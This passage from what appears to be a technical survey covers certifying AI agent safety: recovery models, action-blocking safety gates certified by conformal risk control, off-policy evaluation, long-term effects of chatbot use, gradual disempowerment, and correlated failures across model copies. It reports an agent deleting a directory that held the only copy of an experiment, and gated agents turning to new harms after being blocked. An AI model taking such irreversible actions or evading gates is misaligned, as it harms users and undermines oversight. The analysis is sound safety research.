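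*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* uses a simple model of recovery. At each step, an error contaminates a clean run with probability q. A contaminated run then, at each step, returns to normal with probability r or fails permanently with probability b. Suppose q is 0.1% and b is 1%. The probability that a 1,000-step task fails is 9% if r is 9%, but 37% if r is 1%. An evaluator who measures only how often agents introduce errors would miss this difference.

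Recovery helps less when the harm is irreversible. In one run that Rahman and colleagues describe, an agent ran out of disk space and deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long experiment. The benchmark scored the task as solved. Rahman and colleagues found 65 unsafe actions in their audit, 75% of them irreversible. An episode test for safety therefore has to examine the whole run, since the final result may not show the damage.

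Some harms come only from several steps combined. Ten bank transfers may each be acceptable but together exceed a daily limit. A scorer that sees one transfer at a time will pass them all, so it needs the running total as well.

### When a safety gate blocks steps

Developers can place a *gate* between an agent and its tools. The gate inspects each proposed action, often with a second model as a judge, and blocks the action if it looks harmful. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, July 2026) proves that developers cannot, in general, calculate the remaining risk by taking recordings of the agent without a gate and removing the actions the gate would have blocked, because blocking an action can change what the agent does next.

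The proof compares two systems that take two steps each. Without a gate, both propose a harmful first action in 10% of episodes and never propose a harmful second one. The judge gives every action the same score, so the gate can't separate harmful first actions from harmless ones. If the gate blocks the first action, system A continues harmlessly, but system B proposes a harmful second action half the time. A gate that blocks only the first step therefore lowers the risk from 10% to zero in system A but raises it to 50% in system B. Recordings made without a gate look the same for both systems, so no amount of such data can show which one the developer has.

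Ray also tested gates on a small agent in scenarios containing hidden instructions to do harm. Over 949 episodes, the stricter gate cut the share of successful attacks from 4.7% to 0.4%, but it blocked 78% of the agent's actions, and task success fell from 25.4% to 18.0%. In a separate comparison of 389 tasks with and without this gate, 34 attacks succeeded only without it and 5 only with it. For a more lenient gate, the numbers were 29 and 22. Ray takes the attacks that succeeded only with a gate as proof that gates change behaviour. A model's randomness can also make two runs differ, so an evaluator measuring this effect should repeat each task several times.

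Ray uses conformal risk control, a method of choosing a setting from test data, to certify gates. The developer collects examples of harmful actions and sets the gate's threshold so that the expected chance of letting one through is at most δ/H. By the union bound, the expected share of episodes in which a harmful action gets through is then at most δ.

The certificate assumes *exchangeability* at each step, meaning that the harmful actions in the calibration data and those proposed in deployment could swap places without changing any probabilities. The steps within an episode don't have to be independent. But the assumption fails if blocking an action leads the agent to try a new kind of harm, because recordings made without a gate contain no examples of it.

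The certificate also requires a lot of data. With n harmful examples, conformal risk control can't guarantee a miss rate below 1/(n + 1). For a 1% limit over 1,000 steps, the developer needs at least 99,999 harmful examples. With fewer, the only qualifying threshold blocks everything. In Ray's tests with one step and a 5% limit, all 23 judges blocked everything. The data contained 35 harmful examples, and each calibration used about half of them. With 18 examples, the lowest possible guarantee is 5.3%.

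Calibrating on whole episodes removes the factor H. Each episode scores 1 if the gate lets any harmful action through, and 99 episodes can be enough for a 1% limit. The calibration episodes must be exchangeable with episodes in deployment, where the gate is active. The method also requires that making the gate stricter never increases harm, which is false for system B.

A simpler approach is to finalize the gate first and then run 299 fresh episodes with it in place. If none of them contains harm, the evaluator has a 1% certificate for the agent and gate together, which holds however the agent reacts to being blocked.

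### Judging a new system by an old system's logs

Developers often have many logs of an older system and want to use them to estimate the risk of a new one. A system's *policy* is the rule by which it chooses its actions, and for an agent this includes the model, its instructions and any gate. *Off-policy evaluation* estimates the results of one policy from episodes recorded under another.

A standard method, *importance sampling*, gives more weight to logged episodes that the new policy would have been more likely to produce. The weight of an episode is

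W = (π₁/μ₁) · (π₂/μ₂) · … · (π_H/μ_H)

where μ₁ is the probability that the old policy gave to the action it took at step 1, and π₁ is the probability that the new policy would have given to the same action. The weighted average of the harm is an unbiased estimate for the new policy, as long as the old one sometimes took every action that the new one might take.

However, very few logged episodes may carry any weight in the estimate. Suppose the old policy tosses a coin to choose between two actions at each of 20 steps, and the new policy always takes the first action. Only one logged episode in 2²⁰, or about a million, matches the new policy throughout. Collecting 299 matching episodes would take about 313 million logged ones, and every further step doubles that number. Episodes match more often when the policies are more similar, but matches are still rare when episodes are long. If the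 old policy takes the new policy's action 99% of the time, only one 1,000-step episode in 23,000 matches.

Better statistics can't avoid this without further assumptions. If harm follows only when the agent takes the first action at all 20 steps, logs that don't contain that sequence look the same whether or not the harm exists.

An evaluator can assume that the system moves among a limited number of states and that what happens next depends only on the current state and action. The evaluator can then estimate each transition from the logs and combine the results, even if no logged episode matches the new policy from start to finish. This assumption is hard to apply to language model agents because their state includes everything they have read and written, so it almost never repeats exactly. Importance sampling can't estimate the effect of adding a gate to a system that never had one, because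 the logs contain no episodes with blocked actions to reweight.

### Worst cases step by step

The expected total harm of a task is the sum of the expected harms at each step, whether or not the steps are independent. A plan that minimises expected harm from the start also remains the best plan at later steps. This isn't always true of a plan that minimises CVaR, the average loss in a stated worst fraction of cases, such as the worst 5%.

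Suppose half of all episodes cause no loss. In the other half, a database gets damaged and the agent must choose between two repairs. A cautious repair always causes a loss of 4, while a risky one causes a loss of 7 or 0 with equal probability. The developer wants to minimise CVaR over the worst half of episodes.

Before the episode starts, the worst half of outcomes is all the episodes with a damaged database. Their average loss is 4 with the cautious repair and 3.5 with the risky one, so the risky repair is better. Once the database is damaged, the worst half of the remaining outcomes has a loss of 4 with the cautious repair and 7 with the risky one, so the cautious repair looks better. An agent that minimises CVaR afresh at each step will choose the cautious repair, making the CVaR of the whole episode 4 instead of 3.5. This reversal is called *time inconsistency*.

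The developer can keep the best plan from changing partway through the task by fixing the value of ρ in Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula at the start and having the agent track its total loss so far. This works because the remaining problem is to minimise an ordinary average.

For certification, CVaR has a rule similar to the union bound. The CVaR of a total is at most the sum of the CVaRs of its parts, with each part measured over all episodes. But this bound can be very loose. Suppose each of 1,000 steps causes a loss of 1 in a different 0.1% of episodes. Every episode then has a total loss of exactly 1, so the CVaR of the total is 1. But each step's CVaR at the worst 1% is 0.1, so the rule gives a bound of 100.

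### Why privacy losses add up reliably

*Differential privacy* is a guarantee for which small losses at each step do give a useful limit on the total. It applies to programs that publish statistics about a set of personal records and add random noise to protect individuals. A program M is ε-differentially private if, for any two sets of records D and D′ that differ in one person's data, and for any set of outputs S,

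P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) is in S)

With a small ε, the published output reveals little about whether any particular person's data was included.

If a program answers k questions, each with privacy loss ε, the total loss is at most kε. The probability of a series of answers is the product of the probabilities of each answer given the earlier ones. Changing one person's data multiplies each of these probabilities by at most e^ε, and so multiplies their product by at most e^(kε). The bound holds even if someone chooses each question after seeing the previous answers.

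A sharper rule makes use of the fact that the losses partly cancel out. If the guarantee may fail by a small additional probability δ, the total loss is at most

ε · √(2k · ln(1/δ)) + kε · (e^ε − 1)

For 1,000 questions with ε = 0.01 each, simple addition gives a total ε of 10. With δ set to one in a million, the sharper rule gives 1.76.

These rules work because the limit on each answer holds for every possible set of records and history. Similarly, if an agent's chance of error at each step were at most q after every possible history, a task of H steps would contain an error with probability at most 1 − (1 − q)ᴴ, even if the steps were not independent. But an error rate from testing is an average over the histories that came up in the test. A sample can't show that the limit holds after every history, for the same reason that it can't put a limit on the worst input. In differential privacy,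 the limit follows from a mathematical proof about the noise the program adds, so nobody has to estimate it from examples.

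## Can slow effects on people and institutions be certified when there is only one history?

No mathematical proof of this kind limits what a thousand conversations with an AI system do to a person. Someone may ask a chatbot for help every day, get a good answer each time, and after a year be unable to do the same work alone. Tests of single answers miss effects like this, which appear only after repeated exposure. Other effects, such as a shift of power from people to AI systems, come from everyone's use together. Certifying that these won't happen is difficult because there is only one society to observe.

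### Following people instead of answers

An evaluator can measure the effects of repeated exposure by treating each person as one example. She randomly assigns people to use an AI system or not, follows both groups for a year, and scores each person 1 if they can no longer pass a given test unaided and 0 if they can. The effect is the difference between the two groups' average scores. As with a fairness gap, 1,476 people per group are again enough to estimate it to within 5 percentage points at 95% confidence.

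Recruiting enough people is feasible, but the study still has to last a year. Following twelve people for a month each can replace following one person for twelve months only if the harm builds up at a steady rate. By the end of the year the developer will probably have replaced the model, and the certificate applies only to the old one.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) shows that scoring a model's answers can miss harm to the people who use it. In the second experiment, which kept 585 people after exclusions, about half could ask GPT-5 for help with 11 fraction problems. The model already had the correct solutions, so a test of its answers would have found nothing wrong. The researchers then removed it without warning. People who had used it solved 71% of the last three problems, compared with 77% in the control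 group, and the 95% confidence interval for the loss was roughly 1 to 12 points. The first experiment found a larger gap (57% against 74%), but its exclusion rules may have kept weaker participants in the AI group. Each session lasted about 15 minutes, so the results don't show whether the effect grows with months of use or is gone the next day.

People's performance with AI help is also a poor guide to what they can do alone. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), which used logic puzzles, aided performance overestimated later unaided performance by an average of 0.22 correct items per minute.

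### What four weeks of chatbot use can show

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or freely chosen topics. On average, loneliness and contact with other people both fell slightly. But every group used a chatbot, so holidays or the season could also explain these changes.

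Participants who chatted longer each day ended up lonelier and more dependent on the chatbot, and socialised less. The analysis adjusts for their starting scores, but participants chose how long to chat, and something else that happened during the month could have caused both the chatting and the loneliness. The comparison between voice and text is also less reliable than the random assignment suggests. Voice users were slightly less lonely after an adjustment for time spent chatting, but the voices made people chat longer, and adjusting for something the treatment changed can distort the result.

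The best evidence on how effects accumulate comes from Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They changed the internal activations of Llama 3.1 70B to make five versions, ranging from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship. In one trial, 2,028 British adults talked to one version every weekday for four weeks. In another, 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered questions a month later.

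In the first session, people found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones, on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session the advantage had shrunk to 4 points. Meanwhile, sadness when conversations ended rose by about 2 points a week, and faster with the relationship-seeking versions. After the month, users of those versions were also more inclined to seek AI companionship in future, by 5.8 points, whereas a single conversation had no detectable effect a month later. A developer who relied on first-session ratings would therefore overestimate how much people will like such a model and miss their growing attachment to it. (People did not get a random choice between the two trials, so comparisons between them are weaker evidence than comparisons between versions.)

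One trial result comes close to a certificate. Emotional health after four weeks was the same whether people used a relationship-seeking or a relationship-avoiding version of the AI, with a 95% confidence interval of ±0.05 standard deviations for the difference. This limits the average harm of choosing the relationship-seeking version for four weeks. It does not limit the harm in a second month, or the harm to a minority if other people benefit. In the same trial, 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less, and Kirk and colleagues estimate one additional person with this pattern for every 23 who used a relationship-seeking version.

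Few trials include a group that uses no AI. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) included one and assigned the other participants to use Replika, a companion chatbot, for three weeks. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) seems to describe the same trial, with 183 participants and a comparison group that played word games. Four weeks after the trial ended, the word games were more habit-forming than Replika. But with so few people, a simple comparison has a margin of error of about ±0.29 standard deviations, nearly six times as wide as in the British trial.

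### A year of follow-up, or a million conversations

Longer studies lose participants. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, and reached 439 of them again about 12 months later. Those who were still heavily engaged had lower wellbeing and spent less time with other people in person. But the second survey measured all three at once, so unhappiness may have led people to use chatbots heavily, rather than heavy use making them unhappy. Engagement at the start had no direct association with wellbeing a year later.

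The missing participants would be a serious problem even in a randomised trial. Suppose 44 of the 439 had become dependent, a rate of 10%. Among all 1,182, the rate could be anywhere from 3.7%, if nobody who dropped out became dependent, to 66.6%, if they all did. Narrowing this range requires an assumption about why people dropped out.

Company logs contain far more data. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Anthropic, used language models to classify 1.5 million claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. It looked for the potential to disempower users, meaning to distort their beliefs, replace their value judgements or take over decisions that should reflect their values. Severe potential to distort beliefs, such as confirming a delusion, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. Users showed signs of having adopted a distorted belief in 0.048%.

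These are per-example averages, and the sample is large enough to estimate them precisely, apart from classifier errors. But the study rated each conversation separately and did not follow users, so it cannot distinguish a few users whose delusions are confirmed repeatedly from many users who experience this once. The risk of lasting harm probably differs greatly between the two cases.

The same study classified more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose over the period. Sharma and colleagues cannot tell whether the rise came from changes in the model's behaviour, in the kind of people who leave ratings, or in users' willingness to confide in the model. Users also gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average, so satisfaction scores would not have revealed the problem.

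### When one person's use affects another

In an A/B test, a company gives a product to randomly chosen users and compares them with everyone else. The comparison measures the product's effect only if one person's use doesn't change another person's outcome. When it does, statisticians call this *interference*.

Interference can hide a harm. Suppose pairs of friends spend ten hours a week together, and one friend in each pair gets a companion chatbot. If each pair then spends two fewer hours together, users and non-users have both lost two hours, so the A/B test finds no effect.

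Testing a product on only some people can also show a benefit that disappears when everyone has it. Suppose 1,000 applicants compete for 100 interviews, and 500 of them get an AI writing assistant. If those 500 win 75 of the interviews, their success rate is 15%, compared with 5% for the others. Once all 1,000 have the assistant, there are still only 100 interviews, so the success rate is back to 10%.

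The usual remedy is to randomise whole communities, such as schools or towns, so that people who affect one another get the same treatment. Each community then counts as one example, so a trial needs 1,476 schools in each group instead of 1,476 people, however many pupils the schools have. It needs fewer if results vary little between schools. For a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a town's last local newspaper closes, finding no closures in 59 towns with the AI system would support an upper limit of 5% on the closure rate.

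Evaluators can also switch a system on and off for everyone in randomly chosen weeks. A year provides 52 such periods, but the method only works for effects that fade quickly. People who lose a skill while the system is on don't regain it as soon as it is off. If an effect takes five years to build up and five to fade, a decade is barely enough for one comparison. If the effect spreads through a national labour market or the internet, randomising towns doesn't help either, because the whole country is one example.

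### Better essays that are more alike

Some collective effects are easy to measure. Suppose people writing stories without AI choose among 50 equally popular plots, and readers rate the average story 6 out of 10. With AI, the average rating rises to 8, but writers choose among only 5 equally popular plots. The chance that two stories share a plot rises from 2% to 20%, although a reader who rates one story at a time sees only an improvement.

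Diversity is the expected difference between two randomly chosen texts, so it has degree two. If the differences lie between 0 and 1, then 738 separate pairs of texts, from 1,476 writers, are enough to estimate diversity to within 0.05.

*Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) summarises several experiments with this pattern. In one, by Doshi and Hauser, AI-assisted stories were rated more creative but were more similar to one another. In another, by Moon, Green and Kushlev, essays by people added two to eight times as much to collective diversity as essays by GPT-4. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) cites an analysis of 880,000 texts in which language models made the writing more uniform without changing its core content.

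Whether AI makes writing more or less uniform depends on the feature measured. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) compared 6,875 essays in five conditions on six structural features. AI raised the quality in every condition and made some features more uniform, but the essays varied more in how many perspectives they included. With more specific instructions, the same model increased the variety in depth of argument instead of reducing it. A certificate for diversity therefore has to specify which feature it covers and how people use the model.

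It also covers only writers who work independently. Over time, people will read AI-assisted texts and developers will train new models on them. This may reduce diversity further, but no sample of today's essays can show by how much.

### Decisions that change the people they judge

Fair lending is the standard example of such feedback. In *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018) prove that common fairness rules can harm the group they are meant to protect, even when a lender that only maximises profit would not harm it.

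To see how, suppose repaying a loan raises a person's credit score by 75 points and defaulting lowers it by 150. For someone who repays with probability r, the expected change is

75r − 150(1 − r) = 225r − 150

which is positive only if r is above two thirds. If the bank makes a profit only when r is at least 80%, it will lend only to people whose scores rise on average. A rule that requires equal approval rates may make it lend to members of the poorer group with r = 50%, and their scores fall by an average of 37.5 points. If the additional borrowers have r = 75%, however, the same rule raises their scores by about 19 points. An audit of approval rates looks the same in both cases.

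An evaluator can certify this one-step effect by waiting until the outcomes of the loans are known. The change in one person's score depends only on that person, so the average change is a per-example average. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) uses such individual measures to set limits that a trained model must meet.

The effects are harder to predict over many rounds. In a 2020 simulation study, D'Amour and colleagues ran a similar lending model for many rounds. Requiring equal opportunity in every round did not produce equal opportunity over the whole run, for the same reason that a bank can be unfair overall even if each of its two branches is fair. The gap in credit scores could also widen while the poorer group received more loans. These results depend on the simulation's rules, such as how far a default lowers a score.

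*Performative prediction* is the general theory of predictions that change what they predict, and *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (2024) treats delayed impact as a case of it. Let D₀ be the distribution of examples before deployment and D₁ the distribution that deployment brings about. A test estimates the average harm under D₀, but people will experience the average under D₁. For scores between 0 and 1,

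harm under D₁ ≤ harm under D₀ + d(D₀, D₁)

where d is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. If a test certifies a limit of 1% and deployment shifts no probability by more than 2 points, the harm afterwards is at most 3%. The figure of 2 points cannot come from the test. Someone has to derive it from knowledge of how people will react, or measure it after deployment.

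### When one history is enough

A single history can sometimes support a certificate. *Monitoring Algorithmic Fairness under Partial Observations* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Mallik, 2023) provides one for systems that have fixed rules, have settled into a steady state and stop being affected by their past within a known time. If a lending system's past stops affecting it within a month, ten years of records contain about 120 nearly independent stretches.

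A society adapting to AI doesn't meet these conditions. Its rules change as it adapts, the worry is that it won't settle in its current state, and some changes may never fade.

### Gradual disempowerment

In 2025, Kulveit and colleagues argued that AI could cause a *gradual disempowerment* of humanity without a sudden takeover. People have influence over economies, cultures and states because these now depend on their work and participation. As AI systems become better and cheaper substitutes, companies and governments have good reasons to replace people in one role after another. Institutions then need people less and have less reason to serve them. Losing influence in one area also weakens people's position in the others, until the process is effectively irreversible.

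Critics accept parts of this. *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a post of rough notes, agrees that cultures have so far had to keep people alive and productive, and that this constraint disappears if AI makes human labour obsolete. But its author thinks the story is convincing only if AI systems have the wrong goals or power becomes concentrated among a few people. A commenter on the post *Gradual Disempowerment* likewise finds a concentration of power among humans more plausible than the complete disempowerment of humanity.

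Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that the scenario includes only feedback that makes matters worse. It leaves out conflict, though people who lose jobs or influence may organise, vote, strike or ban the technology. This is a strong objection to treating the outcome as the natural continuation of current trends, but it doesn't show that resistance would come in time or succeed.

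Parts of the argument can be measured now with ordinary samples, including how often officials overrule an AI recommendation, how well they work on a day without AI, and what share of new articles AI wrote. Researchers need to choose these indicators carefully because formal authority can outlast real power. For example, Britain's tax office still collects taxes in the king's name. Similarly, a human signature on every decision would not prove that humans are in control.

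We need a causal model to judge whether these trends reinforce one another, whether people will resist, and whether the changes are reversible. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) offers one for a single person who relies on an AI adviser. It measures disempowerment as the value the person could originally have achieved alone, minus the value they can expect with the adviser. A trial can estimate the first value from a randomly chosen group without the adviser. The same comparison can't be made for institutions, because there is no second society without AI.

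Models of institutions therefore depend heavily on assumed numbers. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) assumes that institutions lose 8% of their capacity each year, a figure based partly on studies of outsourcing, and also tries values from 3% to 15%. If capacity shrank at a constant rate, it would halve in about eight years at 8%, 23 years at 3% and just over four years at 15%. Tracking officials for several years could narrow that range, but it would not show whether the decline would continue at the same rate once people noticed it.

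## What does a low failure rate say about many copies failing at once?

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many of its traffic lights. Waymo had about 1,000 driverless taxis in the city, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). The cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm it is safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in confirmation requests created a backlog. Some cars waited so long that they added to the traffic jams. The mayor heard that Waymos were blocking emergency vehicles and phoned the company's chief executive to have them removed.

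Sending one car at a time to a dark signal would not have revealed this problem, because a single car gets its answer quickly. Suppose 40 remote workers can each answer one request a minute. If 1,000 cars each send one request an hour, about 17 arrive per minute and no car waits long. If each car sends one every ten minutes, 100 arrive per minute and the backlog grows by 60 every minute. Waymo says its procedure had worked in smaller outages.

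### One expected failure, two kinds of fleet

Suppose 1,000 copies of a system each have a 0.1% chance of failing on a given day. The table compares what happens if the copies fail independently with what happens if they always fail together.

| | Independent failures | Failures always together |
|---|---|---|
| Expected failures per day | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of at least one failure | 63% | 0.1% |
| Chance of ten or more failures | about 1 in 10 million | 0.1% |
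| Chance that all 1,000 fail | 10⁻³⁰⁰⁰ | 10⁻³ |

The second fleet has far fewer days with any failure. Both fleets do the same average damage if damage is proportional to the number of failures, but the second does more if damage grows faster than that, as it does when stalled cars block the streets for everyone else. If damage grows with the square of the number of failures, for example, the first fleet averages about 2 units of damage per day and the second 1,000.

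Tests of single copies cannot distinguish these fleets, but a low failure rate does limit how often many copies fail at once. All 1,000 copies cannot fail together more often than any one of them fails, so the chance that they all fail is at most 0.1%. Markov's inequality extends this bound to smaller numbers of copies. If the expected number of failures is one, the chance of k or more is at most 1/k, however the failures depend on one another. The chance that at least 500 copies fail on the same day is therefore at most 0.2%.

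That is enough for some purposes. But if a regulator wants the chance that all the copies fail to be below one in a million, an evaluator needs either about three million tests of single copies with no failures or evidence about how the copies' failures are related.

### Why separate programs fail on the same inputs

Copies can fail together because they share a resource, such as Waymo's remote workers, or because they receive the same difficult input. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) analysed the second cause for programs that separate teams write to the same specification. Their model uses a *difficulty function* θ(x), the probability that a randomly chosen program fails on input x. For a given x, two independently written programs both fail with probability θ(x)². For a random input X, the probability is the average of this:

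P(both fail) = E[θ(X)²] = (E[θ(X)])² + Var(θ(X))

The first term is the probability that both programs would fail if their failures were independent. The second, the variance of difficulty across inputs, is zero only if every input is equally difficult. When one program fails, the input is probably hard, so the other program is more likely to fail too.

Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, give an example with five possible inputs. One makes up 99% of use and never causes a failure. On each of the other four, a randomly chosen program has a chance of failing between 0.1 and 0.7. Overall, a random program fails 0.58% of the time. If two programs failed independently, both would fail together 0.0034% of the time. The true figure is 0.37%, about 110 times as high. When one program fails, the other has a 64% chance of failing too. Adding a third program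 lowers the chance that all of them fail only to 0.24%.

The same formula applies to copies of one language model, where θ(x) is the chance that the model fails on prompt x. Two copies that receive separate random prompts fail independently, but two that receive the same random prompt both fail with probability E[θ(X)²]. This probability has degree two, so an evaluator can estimate it by running every prompt twice. If the model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, θ(x) is either 0 or 1, and a second copy given that prompt fails whenever the first does.

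Littlewood and Miller later extended the model to teams that have to use different methods, such as different programming languages. The variance then becomes a covariance:

P(both fail) = E[θ_A(X)] · E[θ_B(X)] + Cov(θ_A(X), θ_B(X))

If the inputs that are hard for method A are easy for method B, the covariance is negative and joint failures are rarer than they would be if the methods failed independently. Littlewood and colleagues doubt that anyone could justify assuming this in a real application. They conclude that developers have to measure the dependence between versions, and cannot multiply two failure rates of one in 1,000 to claim a joint failure rate of one in a million.

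Engineers who assess nuclear plants often use a cruder description, the *beta-factor model*. It assumes that a share β of each component's failures comes from a common cause that disables all the components at once, while the rest are independent. For n components that each fail with a small probability p,

P(all fail) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)ⁿ

With p = 0.1% and β = 10%, the probability that two components both fail is about one in 10,000, a tenth of the probability that one fails. Adding more components, even a thousand, hardly changes this because the common cause disables them all. Engineers can't estimate β by testing one component, so they have to use records of joint failures or experience with similar equipment.

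### How much is another copy worth?

If N scores each have variance σ² and every pair has correlation ρ, the variance of their average is σ²(1 + (N − 1)ρ)/N. The *effective sample size* is the number of independent scores whose average would have the same variance:

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

The effective number of independent copies never exceeds 1/ρ, however large N is. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) let copies of Llama 3.1 8B bet on which of two answers to a question was true. The correlation between their errors (ρ) was 0.70, so ten copies were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. Markets with between 5 and 40 copies were no more accurate than a single copy.

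The formula also applies to test results. The stress test had 9,000 answers, 100 for each of 90 prompts. If answers to the same prompt had a correlation of 0.5, each set of 100 would give about as much information as two independent answers, and the whole test about as much as 178.

Effective sample size describes the precision of an average. It doesn't give the chance that all the copies fail together, because pairwise correlations don't determine that chance when there are three or more copies. Suppose three copies each fail on half of the inputs, and every pair fails together on a quarter, as they would if failures were independent. All three never fail together if a quarter of the inputs cause no failures and the rest each cause exactly two, split equally among the pairs. But the same individual and pairwise rates also occur if all three fail together on a quarter of the inputs and exactly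 one fails on each of the rest, split equally among the copies.

In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) found that 67 language models from 21 providers all gave wrong answers to the same 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems, or 5.2% (95% confidence interval 3.0% to 8.1%). A standard statistical model based on the correlations between pairs of language models predicted only 2.1% to 2.3%, depending on the version. The gap between the observed and predicted rates grew with the number of language models, as it would if some problems were too hard for all of them. Errors in the answer key would produce the same pattern, though, and with only 17 problems, a few such errors would change the result considerably.

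The format of the questions had a large effect. When 52 models answered 130 graduate-level science questions with multiple-choice options, at least one model got each question right. With that many models, one may guess correctly. Chen then removed the options and had a panel of five language models grade the answers. This time, every model tested got the same 10 of 79 questions wrong. A multiple-choice test can therefore make joint failure look much rarer than it would be in ordinary use, where nobody supplies the options.

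### Twenty-seven students and 48 coding agents

In *N-version programming*, separate teams each write a version of the same program, and the system runs all the versions and takes the majority output. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such versions fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 test cases and then ran on the same million random inputs.

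The programs were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs. But two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as if they had failed independently, and on two inputs eight programs failed at once. One program failed on 323 inputs, and a program from the other university failed on all of them. Some mistakes were natural. Four students, for example, compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results in borderline cases because of rounding.

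In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI. They tried 69 combinations of coding tool, language model and programming language, and 48 produced a program that passed the 200 test cases. Of a million random inputs, 429 made at least two versions fail, compared with the 115 expected if the versions failed independently. Changing the programming language often made no difference. Of the 146 pairs of programs in different languages where both failed at least once, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs. The most common mistake was in finding the smallest circle around three points. Many programs used the circle that passes through all three, which is sometimes larger than necessary.

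Majority voting still helped. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single version to 131 for a group of three, and the worst case fell from 10,469 to 419. One simple explanation that fits these figures is that 18 of the 48 versions fail on the same 419 inputs. A group of three then fails on those inputs whenever it contains at least two of the 18, which happens in 31% of groups and gives an average of 131 failures. If so, voting removed nearly all the failures unique to one version but not those caused by the shared mistake.

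In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (July 2026), Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues tested programs that twelve models wrote for 224 contest problems, after discarding those that failed basic tests. On the study's measure of reliability, which runs from 0 to 1, single programs averaged 0.88. Voting raised this to 0.90 with three programs and 0.91 with five, less than half the improvement possible if the programs had failed independently. When all the programs came from the same model, voting achieved only about a quarter of the possible improvement. Varying the wording of the prompts made almost no difference. Failures also overlapped more on extreme inputs, such as the largest size a problem allows, where a backup matters most.

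### Do different models make different mistakes?

*Algorithmic monoculture* is when many decision-makers rely on the same model or very similar ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined whether different models also make the same mistakes. Among 71 models on a multiple-choice test, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. In a second dataset of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

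Stronger models had more distinctive failures in the study by Nogueira and colleagues, which seems to contradict this, but the two studies measured different things. Kim and colleagues looked at whether two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong, and accurate models may be wrong mainly on questions with one especially tempting wrong answer. Nogueira and colleagues looked at whether two programs failed the same tests more often than their failure rates would predict. Neither result shows that joint failures will disappear as models improve.

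Auditing one organisation at a time can miss the consequences. Kim and colleagues simulated firms that each interview the top quarter of the same applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, 0.3% would get no interview anywhere. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. If all 20 used one model that always produced the same ranking, 75% would get none. Each firm's own records look the same in every case, because it always interviews 25% of applicants. But exclusion isn't always an error, since 20 perfectly accurate firms would also agree on whom to reject. The harm falls on people whom the models wrongly rate as weak and who have nowhere else to apply.

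Forecasts have a similar problem. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 forecasting questions whose outcomes are now known. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77, so by the formula for effective sample size the three were equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. Part of this correlation is unavoidable, because the error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for everyone. Two people who correctly give a coin toss a 50% chance make identical errors without sharing any bias. Spiro detected no influence of the models on human forecasters, but the study was too small to detect a modest one.

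Part of the similarity comes from training. Begin and colleagues compared models before and after preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the answers that raters prefer. In one family of models, this step raised the correlation between copies from 0.56 to 0.80 for the smaller model and from 0.47 to 0.75 for the larger one. Across four model families, the correlation between different models was 0.40, compared with 0.68 between copies of the same model. At a correlation of 0.40, ten forecasters are equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones.

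### When redundancy still helps

These results are a strong argument against multiplying failure rates, but not against using more than one system. In the example with five inputs, adding a second program reduced the failure rate from 0.58% to 0.37%, although the programs' failures were far from independent. Littlewood and colleagues report that in every controlled experiment they knew of, systems with several versions were more reliable on average than single versions. In the 1986 experiment, groups of three were on average about ten times as reliable as single programs, although some groups were worse than some single programs.

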